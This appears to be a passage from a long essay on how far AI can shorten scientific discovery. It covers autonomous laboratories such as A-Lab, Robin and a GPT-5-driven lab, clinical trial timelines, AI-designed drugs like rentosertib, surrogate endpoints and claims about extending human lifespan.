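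Copying from another cell line is still useful when the cell of interest can't be grown in a dish. But Burke's remark means that most of the information came from the experiments rather than the reasoning. The contest doesn't settle whether more data or better methods would help most. The sequencing company Illumina (2026) won by a wide margin and credited its Billion Cell Atlas, a large collection of its own experiments. Illumina sells the machines that produce such data, so it has an interest in that explanation. Second place went to two independent researchers who used only public data and spent much of their effort making 222 datasets comparable. Their success suggests that existing experiments contain more information than most teams had extracted, as Yudkowsky would expect.

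### Learning from old weather

Hurricane forecasting is a more successful case. Google DeepMind trained a forecasting model on decades of global weather records and on nearly 5,000 past cyclones. In 2025 the company reported that the model predicted a storm's path five days ahead about as accurately as the leading conventional system did three and a half days ahead. The model was then among the best at predicting storms' paths in that year's Atlantic hurricane season.

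A gain of this size fits Amodei's expectation that AI would forecast chaotic systems only slightly further ahead, and it could save lives. The old records evidently contained patterns that conventional methods had missed. But the model still needs new measurements of the atmosphere for every forecast, and it can learn from past storms only because future storms behave much like them.

### Why folding was a good problem for AI

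AlphaFold 2 depended on a large archive of comparable entries. A protein's structure is a list of atomic positions, and two laboratories studying the same protein should get nearly the same list. Journals also made researchers deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank before publishing. Experiments on cells are much less uniform. The runners-up in the 2026 contest had to reconcile different laboratory methods and even different names for the same gene. Koller's complaint that most of biology is still unmeasured also applies to cells.

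AlphaFold also had a clear target. Most proteins in the archive have one main shape, and anyone can measure how far a prediction is from it. But a cell's response depends on the type of cell, the dose and when it is measured, and researchers don't agree on how to score a prediction of it. In the 2025 contest, teams found they could raise one of their scores by exaggerating every predicted change. They could also ignore another measure, the average error for each gene, because the rules didn't penalise them for scoring worse on it than a simple average would. Arc used a broader set of six measures in 2026.

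For a quarter of a century before AlphaFold 2 won, CASP's blind test made it hard for researchers to overstate how well their methods worked. The test needed little extra work, because experimenters were solving the structures anyway and only had to keep the answers private for a while. It also let DeepMind convince sceptical biologists within months. Arc copied the idea, according to Arc Institute's *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative*, but it has to run large experiments specially for each contest.

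The archive is the hardest of these conditions to supply by thinking. An AI could help define a good target or design a fair test in an afternoon. Arc Institute calls data the biggest barrier to an accurate virtual cell and plans more than a billion cell experiments. Laboratories can disturb many thousands of cells at once and measure them within days or weeks, so an archive of cell data might take years to build instead of the five decades that the protein archive took. But an archive of how patients fare ten years after a new treatment would take at least ten years, even if every hospital in the world contributed.

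## Whether AI-run laboratories remove the delay

Robots might build such an archive sooner than people could. In an AI-run laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones.

An AI-run laboratory works in a loop of proposing, making, measuring and updating. To find the temperature at which a reaction gives the most product, for example, the software might propose 40, 80 and 120 degrees. Robots run the reaction at each temperature, and an instrument measures yields of 20, 60 and 30 percent. A program then fits a curve to these results, with a margin of error that widens away from the tested temperatures. It might estimate yields of 58 ± 8 percent at 90 degrees and 45 ± 8 percent at 60 degrees. The robots try 90 degrees next because it has the better chance of beating the best yield so far. This method, called Bayesian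 optimisation, works the same way with ten ingredients as with one temperature.

In 2009 Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University described Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about which yeast genes make which enzymes and grew yeast to test them. The group confirmed Adam's conclusions by hand. Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day, but each lasted up to five days because yeast takes time to grow. Its successor, Eve, could test more than 10,000 compounds a day as possible drugs. In 2015 King's group reported that Eve had identified a compound, already studied as a cancer drug, that blocks an enzyme malaria parasites need.

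### The dispute over A-Lab

The best-known recent example is A-Lab, which Gerbrand Ceder, Yan Zeng and their team built at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California to make inorganic powders. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days.

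The targets were compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. For each one, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it, and a second model chose the temperature. Robotic arms mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and placed it in an X-ray machine. X-rays scatter off a crystal at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so other models used the pattern of peaks to help identify the product. If less than half of the powder was the target, the software identified which unhelpful compounds had formed along the way and proposed a recipe that avoided them. The robots tested 353 recipes, about 21 a day.

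A group of chemists led by Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London soon disputed A-Lab's results. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The group found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds it classed as A-Lab's full successes. In 18 cases, the proposed structure fitted the X-ray pattern very badly. In 24 cases, the supposedly new compound was probably a known one with its atoms in a less orderly arrangement.

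The second error concerns how atoms are arranged in a crystal. In many crystals, two metals share the same set of positions. Chemists call the crystal ordered if the metals alternate in a fixed pattern, and disordered if they are scattered at random. The database that supplied A-Lab's targets contained only ordered crystals, because the calculations behind it can't assign a fraction of an atom to a position. It could therefore list an ordered version of a known disordered compound as a new material.

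One target contained three parts magnesium to one part nickel, combined with oxygen. An ordered crystal would have produced an extra X-ray peak, which the sample lacked. The spacing of the atoms also pointed to disorder. The repeating unit of magnesium oxide is 4.214 ångströms wide and that of nickel oxide is 4.172. The sample's repeating unit was 4.203 ångströms wide, about a quarter of the way from the first to the second, as expected for a random mixture in which a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel. Chemists have studied such mixtures for decades. Another five compounds were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment whose variants the ancient Egyptians used.

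For some of the yellow compounds, X-rays could not have shown whether the crystal was ordered or disordered, because tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally and the two forms produce nearly identical patterns. Repeating the measurement wouldn't have helped. Leeman and colleagues argued that in such cases a chemist should assume the compound is the known one until some other test shows otherwise.

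Ceder replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World (2024), he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, in January 2026. They explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and judged four inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63 percent.

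The critics were right about novelty, and the team largely conceded this in its correction. The new count also treats a disordered version of a target as a success, so it measures how often A-Lab made roughly what the software specified. The team's reanalysis, which independent reviewers checked, is reasonable evidence that the synthesis usually worked in this narrower sense. Leeman and colleagues themselves praised the robotics. More robots would only have repeated the mistakes faster, because the mistakes were in choosing the targets and interpreting the measurements.

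The episode also suggests that checking results could become a bottleneck. A-Lab made the samples in 17 days. Palgrave raised problems soon after publication, but he and his colleagues did not have a full analysis, based partly on numbers they recovered from graphs, for about two months. If every fast run needs two months of expert checking, most of the time saved in the laboratory is lost. Better software could shorten the checking by looking for the two main errors, which are now well known.

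The loop accounted for only six of the 36 confirmed compounds, which depended on what the software learned from A-Lab's own failures. The other 30 came from recipes based on earlier publications. But Szymanski and colleagues found that the learning saved work. Once the software had recorded which pairs of powders react, it could predict the results of some recipes without testing them, which in some cases removed up to 80 percent of the candidates.

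AI-run laboratories have a large backlog of predicted materials to make. In 2023 Google DeepMind predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and judged about 380,000 of them stable, though some of these may turn out to be more ordered versions of known materials. *From prediction to realization* reports that only several hundred AI-predicted stable structures had been made. At A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would take about 310 years to try all 380,000, but a hundred laboratories would take about three. Money can therefore remove this delay by paying for more laboratories.

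Language models add candidate materials more easily than they rule them out. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven models searched for new materials that could carry heat out of computer chips. The models found an average of between 1.3 and 4 such materials per run, according to calculations, but only one proposal from all seven models had a plausible recipe for making it.

### Robin and the eye cells

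Robin, from the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse, automates a different part of the loop. It reads papers, proposes experiments and analyses the data, while people do the laboratory work. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the system to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age.

Robin reviewed 151 papers and listed ten possible mechanisms of the disease. The one it ranked first involves cells behind the retina, which normally clear away worn-out material but do so less well in this disease. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs that might help these cells. Researchers tested the top five, and one, Y-27632, worked. Robin suggested measuring how that drug changed the activity of the cells' genes, and proposed more candidates. Researchers tested ten of them, and the best was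 ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that doctors in Japan already use in the eye.

*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project took two and a half months from the first idea for Robin to a finished paper. This speed came partly from existing research and from the choice of test, not from laboratory robots. One of the papers Robin had found already showed that Y-27632 helped such cells from human donors. The test required only four hours with the drug, although the researchers first had to grow the cells until they covered the dish and then wait another week.

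Interpretation was again a weak point. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the cells' clearing activity 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same data found 1.75-fold. Both analyses favour the drug, but the size of the effect would matter to a doctor. The researchers later repeated the test in cells taken more directly from human eyes, and *Nature* published the work in May 2026. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that Robin's makers do not consider the discovery a bold leap and think it needs more validation. The disease usually worsens over years, and nobody yet knows whether ripasudil slows it in patients.

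### Six rounds in six months

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks came closer to automating the whole loop when they connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston and asked it to find a cheaper way to make a protein. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, uses the contents of broken-open bacteria to make proteins without living cells. The mixture has dozens of possible ingredients that affect one another, so chemists can't easily work out the best recipe.

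In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that GPT-5 designed 29,527 mixtures over six rounds in six months. Further tests brought the total to about 36,000. The ingredients for a gram of the protein ended up costing $422, 40 percent less than the $698 for the best published recipe. Only two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed were badly flawed, including one in which a unit conversion error filled every well with nothing but two sugars.

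The reactions usually ran for 20 hours. Six rounds come to five days, so the unavoidable waiting took up about 3 percent of the six months. Much of the rest presumably went on work that people did between rounds. They adjusted solutions that clogged or settled, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had specified, and improved both the DNA and the bacterial extract. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, reactions sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. The time the reactions needed was hardly a constraint in this project, and a laboratory with more machines and fewer interruptions could have finished much sooner.

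It is harder to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. The results improved sharply in the fourth round, but by then people had improved the ingredients and had given GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the $698 recipe. Smith and colleagues also did not run a human team or an ordinary optimisation program alongside GPT-5 for comparison. The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people filled by hand, because the reaction gets more oxygen there than in the robots' plates. The $698 figure comes from the earlier publication.

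OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the saving applies to one protein and that the work still required experienced people. When the researchers tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, it made enough of six to detect with a standard test.

### How many experiments the software saves

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects published measurements of how much these systems reduce the number of experiments. Each measurement is the number of experiments another method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the software needs. The median was 6, with a range of 1.3 to 100.

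The other method was usually random choice. If 1 percent of all possible mixtures are good enough, the chance of missing them all in *n* random tries is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to one half at *n* = 69. Software six times as efficient would need about 12 tries for the same chance.

But chemists don't choose at random, so the median overstates the gain over an ordinary laboratory. The few comparisons with people are mixed. To find the best setting for a single temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 tries and the software needed ten. In a harder problem with many variables, 50 chemists competed with an optimisation program to improve a reaction. The chemists got better yields in the first five experiments, but the program had overtaken them by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

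The advantage tends to grow with the number of variables, so software helps most where human intuition is weakest. It shrinks in very long searches, because even random choice eventually finds something good. Most of the figures come from simulations or from replaying old data, and only seven of the 33 came from new physical experiments. The figure of 100, which matches Anissimov's guess about a higher intelligence, came from a simulated search that the researchers compared with random choice.

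Cutting the number of experiments sixfold also may not cut the time sixfold, since a laboratory can run random experiments all at once. Adesiji and colleagues counted the experiments but did not measure how long they took.

### Which delays remain

Robots save time by working at night and at weekends, and a simple model shows how much. In the model, each experiment in a series depends on the last and takes an hour to set up, followed by a wait. A person works from nine to five on weekdays, and a robot works all the time.

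| Wait after setting up | Experiments a week, person | Experiments a week, robot |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 10 | 33 |
| 20 hours | 5 | 8 |
| 3 weeks | one every three weeks | one every three weeks |

The robot gets through more than three times as many rounds when the wait is four hours, as in A-Lab's furnaces, but only 1.6 times as many when the wait is 20 hours, as in Ginkgo's incubators. With a three-week wait, its only advantage is that it can run more experiments at once. In practice, it won't work every night, partly because it sometimes needs fixing (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*).

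Robots also save a lot of handling. A person would need months to fill the wells of 480 plates and would make mistakes from boredom. Robots can shorten queues too, if the owner buys more machines.

A laboratory can avoid waiting for cells to grow only if the growth happens before the treatment. Robin's cells grew for more than a week before anyone added a drug. A laboratory that starts a new batch every day has to wait only for the first one, because after that some cells are always ready. But nobody can prepare in advance the part of an experiment that follows a new treatment, so that part takes as long as ever.

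The same is true of anything that has to wear out. If a battery takes two hours to charge and discharge, a thousand cycles take 83 days. In one study in the review by Adesiji and colleagues, software needed two to five times fewer tests than random choice to find long-lasting batteries, but this doesn't shorten each test. Engineers can age batteries faster by heating them, but heat can also cause damage that wouldn't occur in normal use. They therefore have to check the results against batteries that aged at the normal rate.

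Some reactions are slow too. Of the 17 compounds that A-Lab failed to make, 11 involved reactions with little energy to drive them, and four hours in the furnace was not enough to complete them. A person reground some of the failed samples and heated them to a higher temperature, which produced two more of the targets. A-Lab could not do this on its own because nobody had built regrinding into its automated process.

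Robotic laboratories may even lengthen the delay between having a new idea and testing it. A person can often try an idea the same afternoon with materials already in the lab, whereas a robotic laboratory can do only what its builders planned for. GPT-5 suggested several enzymes that might have made the protein cheaper, but the researchers left most of them out because no supplier sold them. A more capable AI could redesign the laboratory or work out how to make the enzymes, but somebody would still have to build the equipment and get it working.

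### Whether experiments now scale like computing

OpenAI argues that in much of the life sciences "the bottleneck is iteration", and that autonomous laboratories are built to remove it. One of Ginkgo's founders told SynBioBeta that the cost of an experiment will increasingly depend on the materials it consumes, so cheaper materials will mean more scientific progress per dollar. On this view, a laboratory would become something like a data centre, where anyone with enough money can buy more results.

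Investors seem to find the case for AI-run laboratories persuasive. Periodic Labs, whose founders include Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of the scientists behind the A-Lab paper, launched in September 2025 with $300 million to build them for materials research. Lila Sciences, which works on biology, chemistry and materials, had raised about $550 million by that October. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced an automated materials laboratory in Britain, to open in 2026. The funding shows what investors expect, but a better test of whether these laboratories remove the delay would be to compare how many days pass between a question and a confirmed answer with and without the robots.

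The comparison with computing is right about parallel work, since a company with twice as many incubators can test twice as many mixtures. But computer chips also became much faster at each step, and a newer incubator does not make bacteria grow faster. Computing power has also become steadily cheaper for decades, and there is no such record for experiments. A 40 percent saving on one protein is a welcome start, but bacterial extract and DNA made up more than 90 percent of the cost of the earlier recipe, and they will not necessarily get cheaper at the same rate.

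James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who builds automated research systems, told Hall that existing laboratories can automate only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. These laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the approach seems to suit molecules better than solids like A-Lab's, because changing a molecule's composition usually alters its structure in an obvious way.

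Automated laboratories will probably become cheaper and less clumsy, and the companies have a good case for experiments that a robot can do and that give a result within a day. Drug discovery involves many of these, including most of the early tests on proteins and cells. Animal experiments face both Zou's limit and Kelly's, because animals are hard for robots to handle and their response to a treatment may take months to appear. A laboratory could automate the feeding, weighing and blood tests in a two-year mouse study, but the results on lifespan would arrive no sooner.

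## How much of a clinical trial's length is unavoidable

Drug trials in people have the same problem as the mouse study, plus delays that most laboratories avoid, such as finding volunteers and getting permission to treat them. These extra delays are often longer. In late-stage trials of drugs for lung scarring, each patient takes the drug for about a year, but a new drug typically spends around ten years in trials and review.

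### What each phase has to show

Companies normally test a drug in three phases. In phase 1 they give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out which doses are safe and how the body handles the drug. In phase 2 they give it to perhaps one or two hundred patients and look for signs that it works. In phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or the usual treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, to show that the benefit is real and outweighs the harms. A regulator then reviews the results.

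The US industry group BIO calculated how long each stage took between 2011 and 2020 and how many drugs got through it.

| Stage | Average time | Drugs that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | 1.3 years | 91% |

The four stages take an average of 10.5 years in total, including the months between trials that companies spend raising money, planning and negotiating with regulators. Estimates vary, and Teslo puts the trials at about seven years. About 8 percent of the drugs that start phase 1 reach the market. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first real test of whether a drug helps patients.

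### Where the time goes

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. In 2023 Bristol Myers Squibb began a phase 3 trial of admilparant, a drug for the disease. About 1,255 patients joined, as Johnson (2026) reported in *ALOFT-IPF*. Doctors measured each patient's forced vital capacity, the most air a person can blow out after a deep breath, at the start and after 52 weeks. In October 2026 the company announced that the lower of two doses had worked. The trial had taken about three years, although each patient's treatment took only one, and recruitment presumably took up most of the rest.

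The 52 weeks are needed because the disease progresses slowly. A patient typically loses around 200 millilitres of capacity a year, so a drug that halved the decline would save 100 millilitres in a year but only about 23 in 12 weeks. The ordinary variation between readings could easily hide a difference of 23 millilitres.

The next table gives plausible times for a trial like this one, with guesses at how far money, better rules and software could cut them.

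| Part of the trial | Now | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and permission | 8 months | 2 months |
| Recruitment | 21 months | 5 months |
| Treating the last patient to join | 12 months | 12 months |
| Analysis | 3 months | 1 month |
| Review | 12 months | 2 months |
| Total | 56 months | 22 months |

The hurried trial is two and a half times as fast, and more than half of its length is spent waiting for lungs to change. Even if every other step were instant, the trial would still take 12 months, so it could never be more than 4.7 times as fast.

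Money helps most with recruitment, because a company can pay more hospitals to take part. Software can also search medical records for suitable patients, but neither money nor software helps much if the disease is very rare. Better rules would shorten planning, for instance by letting one ethics committee approve a trial for all the hospitals involved.

AI may do least to shorten the longest delays. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), the investor Bijan Salehizadeh said he feared that companies would use it for statistics and writing documents rather than for the hard work of negotiating with hundreds of hospitals and enrolling patients. In the table, an AI that made the analysis instant would save three of the 56 months.

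### A vaccine in eleven months

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how much people can shorten the schedule. Chinese scientists shared the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalized the vaccine's design two days later.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since design |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Scientists settle the vaccine's sequence | 0 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose | 63 |
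| 29 May | Phase 2 begins | 137 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins | 196 |
| 16 November | Moderna announces first phase 3 results | 308 |
| 18 December | US regulator authorises emergency use | 340 |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. The design took only two days because researchers had spent years experimenting on related coronaviruses and had learned how to hold the spike protein in the right shape.

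Phase 3 started only two months after phase 2 began, so the two overlapped. This is normally too risky, because a company may pay for an enormous trial of something phase 2 would have ruled out. The US government took on much of the risk. It committed up to $955 million to development and agreed in August to buy 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

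Infections were also frequent, which shortened the trial because researchers can judge a vaccine only once enough volunteers have fallen ill. By the main analysis in late November, 185 volunteers on placebo (only about 1.3 percent of that group) and 11 on the vaccine had caught Covid-19, which put the vaccine's efficacy at about 94 percent. If infections had been ten times rarer, Moderna would have needed ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long.

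Some of the waiting was unavoidable. Volunteers received their two doses four weeks apart, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted safety data on at least half of them for about two months after the second dose. That comes to about three months, roughly a quarter of the 340 days.

A company could also overlap the phases and spend money early in trials for a slow disease. But extra volunteers help only when events are rare, because they don't make late events happen sooner. If a drug protects brain cells that would otherwise have died over the next five years, even a trial of a million people would show almost no benefit in the first month.

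### What regulators changed

In 2025 and 2026 regulators tried to shorten the parts of the process they control. The FDA announced in June 2025 that it would review selected drugs in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. In September 2025 China cut its wait for permission to start a trial from 60 working days to 30 for some innovative drugs. Britain aimed to cut the time to set up a trial from about 250 days to 150 by March 2026.

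The faster US review would save up to about ten months, or 8 percent of the 10.5-year average. That is worthwhile, especially for patients who are dying now, but most of the delay would remain.

In February 2026 the FDA's leaders said that one large trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough for approval. The agency had usually expected two. Companies often run the two trials at the same time, so dropping one saves less time than it might seem. The change may save time mainly by halving the number of patients a company has to find.

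The FDA and the European Medicines Agency also published joint principles on AI in January 2026. According to DeepTech, the agencies judge whether a model is reliable enough based on the question it is used to answer and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A company should therefore find it much easier to get approval for software that sorts trial data than for software that replaces some of the patients.

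### Drugs that began with AI

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is one of the most advanced drugs for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It treats the same lung disease as admilparant. Finding the target and choosing a candidate drug took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the usual time as three to five years.

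In the phase 2a trial, a small early version of phase 2, 71 patients in China took either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine reported that patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost 20.3. The lowest dose did no better than placebo, and the middle one did only slightly better. The smallest change that matters to patients is about 80 millilitres.

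The groups were very small. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that 18 patients started the highest dose and only 12 completed it. Across the trial, seven patients stopped because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking an approved drug for the disease.

The placebo result was also fragile. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* reports the loss the company first announced, 62.3 millilitres instead of 20.3. One placebo patient's two readings before treatment differed by more than 600 millilitres. In a group of 17, an error of that size in one patient shifts the average by about 35 millilitres.

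An earlier drug for the disease, ziritaxestat, had looked almost as good as rentosertib at this stage. *Advances in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis diagnosis and treatment* reports that patients on ziritaxestat gained 25 millilitres in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 70. The gap was 95 millilitres, compared with 119 for rentosertib, but the ziritaxestat trial had only 23 patients. *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* explains that researchers then stopped two phase 3 trials early, after 1,306 people had joined, because the drug did not slow the disease and more patients were dying on it.

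Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of rentosertib's phase 3 trial in July and expects to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. If recruitment takes a year, the results should come in the second half of 2028. The company had announced its phase 2a results in November 2024, about 20 months before phase 3 began. That gap was longer than it took to find the target and design the drug with AI. Much of it was probably spent on planning, fundraising and talks with regulators, which a richer company or a faster regulator could have shortened.

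In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico Medicine acknowledged that speed in the early stages isn't enough, writing that "none of these advances matter" if drugs don't succeed in trials.

AI-originated drugs have done well in phase 1. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) put their success rate at 80 to 90 percent, while BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives the industry average as 40 to 65 percent. BioSpace also reports that the AI drugs had a 40 percent success rate in phase 2, compared with an average of 29 percent.

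The phase 2 figure comes from four successes among ten drugs. Ten drugs with the average success rate would do at least that well about a third of the time, so the figure is little evidence of an advantage. The phase 1 figure is more convincing, but phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves as intended in the body. This fits Koller's complaint about better drugs for the wrong mechanisms.

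Better evidence should come soon. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, 60 of which had completed phase 1.

Isomorphic Labs, which has the closest links to AlphaFold, has no results in people yet. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2025 that he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) was still describing preclinical results and programmes on their way to trials. The company began in 2021, so even the work before trials has taken it five years.

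### The melanoma vaccine

AI also played a part in a major cancer trial of 2026. Moderna and Merck tailor their vaccine for melanoma, a skin cancer, to each patient. They sequence the tumour, and software ranks its mutations by how likely the immune system is to recognise them. The vaccine carries instructions for making up to 34 of the mutated protein fragments.

In August 2026 the companies announced that their phase 3 trial had succeeded. Ynetnews' *Moderna, Merck mRNA melanoma vaccine succeeds in first late-stage cancer trial* (2026) reports that the trial involved 1,137 high-risk patients whose tumours surgeons had already removed. All were offered the immune drug Keytruda, with or without the vaccine. EconoTimes' *INTerpath-001 Results Show 42% Lower Risk of Melanoma Recurrence or Death* (2026) reports that after two years, an estimated 82.2 percent of patients who got both treatments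 were alive without the cancer returning, compared with 70.0 percent of those who got Keytruda alone.

The trial began in July 2023, so the first results took 37 months. The typical patient had been observed for 24.6 of those months, about two thirds of the time, because doctors had to wait for some of the cancers to come back. They are still following the patients to see whether the vaccine helps them live longer.

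DeepTech points out that no group received a vaccine with targets chosen without AI. The trial therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from the software.

An earlier trial of the vaccine, in 157 patients, had found a 44 percent reduction in the risk of recurrence or death, close to the 42 percent found in phase 3. The companies therefore had nearly the right answer in December 2022, but patients waited more than three and a half years for confirmation. Ziritaxestat's early result, however, was badly misleading, and nobody could reliably tell beforehand which of the two results would hold up. If AI could learn to predict this, it would save years without changing how any disease behaves.

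### Large effects and rare harms

The statistics support Amodei's hope that better drugs will need smaller trials. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly 16 × (*s*/*d*)² patients in each, where *d* is the difference the drug makes and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. Suppose changes in lung capacity over a year have a standard deviation of 300 millilitres. A trial of a drug that prevents the loss of 100 millilitres needs 144 patients per group, while a trial of one that prevents the loss of 200 needs only 36.

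That would shorten recruitment a great deal. It might shorten treatment a little, since a large difference shows up sooner, but it wouldn't show that the benefit lasts. It also wouldn't reveal rare harms. If half of the 320 patients in rentosertib's phase 3 trial take the drug, and it seriously harms one person in 1,000, the chance that the trial will include at least one such case is only about 15 percent. Raising the chance to 95 percent takes about 3,000 patients on the drug.

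Moderna's Covid-19 trial gave the vaccine to about 15,000 people, too few to reveal that it occasionally causes inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. Doctors learned this only after millions of people had received it.

Regulators don't have to find every harm before approving a drug. For a disease that kills within a few years, it is reasonable to accept a risk of one in 1,000 and watch for problems after approval. This is much less reasonable for a preventive drug that healthy people would take for decades. Harms that take ten years to appear can't be observed any sooner, whether doctors look for them in a trial or after approval.

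Better prediction could catch some harms earlier. According to *Beyond attenuation*, a previous drug aimed at the same receptor as admilparant slowed the loss of lung capacity, but researchers stopped its trial because of liver problems and three cases of gallbladder inflammation. These were off-target effects, caused by something the molecule did other than block the receptor. With a good enough model, chemists might have predicted them before anyone took the drug.

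Predicting benefits may be harder. Ziritaxestat, which blocked an enzyme that helps make a scar-promoting molecule, failed. Admilparant, which blocks a receptor for the same molecule, met its goal. Someone reasoning from ziritaxestat's failure could easily have abandoned admilparant.

### Measuring something sooner

Trials can also finish earlier if researchers use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that takes the place of the outcome that matters. Lung capacity and the return of a melanoma are both surrogates for survival.

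HIV drug trials are the best example of shortening trials by using an earlier measurement. In early trials, researchers waited to see which patients developed AIDS or died. By the mid-1990s they could measure the amount of virus in the blood, and they had good evidence from several trials that drugs that kept it low also kept patients healthier. The FDA began to grant accelerated approval based on 24 weeks of these measurements, and full approval based on 48 weeks.

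People who have extra irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so doctors prescribed them widely in the 1980s. Researchers then compared the drugs with placebo in about 1,500 patients. Over an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 on placebo. The extra beats were a warning sign, but the drugs could cause deadlier rhythms.

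A surrogate is safe to rely on when nearly all of a drug's effect on the outcome passes through it. Researchers can't establish this from records of untreated patients. They need trials in which a treatment changed the surrogate and the researchers also recorded the outcome. Many such trials already exist, and an AI could search them for better surrogates without waiting for new patients. But a drug that works in an entirely new way could still cause harm that the surrogate doesn't reflect.

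Regulators sometimes approve a drug on a surrogate endpoint and require the company to continue the longer trial. Patients then get the drug years earlier, although nobody learns any sooner whether it helps them live longer. Surrogates would save the most time in the slowest diseases, but those have the fewest finished trials to check surrogates against, and ageing is the extreme case.

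## Whether a treatment for ageing can be tested quickly

No trial has yet shown that a treatment slows human ageing, so investigators have no successful trial to check a surrogate against. Ageing was also Kelly's hardest example, and he is probably right that investigators can't quickly test treatments that slow it, because the benefit takes years to build up. But a treatment that repairs damage in people who are already old could show its benefit much sooner.

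### How long people might live

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* and interviews about it, Kurzweil predicted that people who look after themselves would reach "longevity escape velocity" by about the early 2030s. From then on, each year of research would add at least a year to their life expectancy.

Amodei suggested in his 2024 essay that AI might double the human lifespan. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes his reasoning that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so a second doubling to 150 would be "on trend". PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports that he said at Davos that AI might make this possible in five to ten years. He presumably meant that the treatments might exist by then, since today's 75-year-olds could not turn 150 before the next century.

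The twentieth-century trend is weak support for this. Much of the gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, and a child who survives measles may gain 70 years of life. Rich countries have few such deaths left to prevent. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so halving the risk at every age would add only about eight years to life expectancy. Raising life expectancy from 78 to 150 would require either cutting the risk at every age about 500-fold (nine halvings) or making it rise much more slowly with age. Amodei acknowledged that the methods would have to be different this time.

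S. Jay Olshansky, who studies longevity at the University of Illinois Chicago, is the best-known sceptic. In 2024 he and his colleagues reported that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries had risen more slowly since 1990 than before. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, they concluded that further radical life extension there "remains implausible" unless new technologies address ageing itself.

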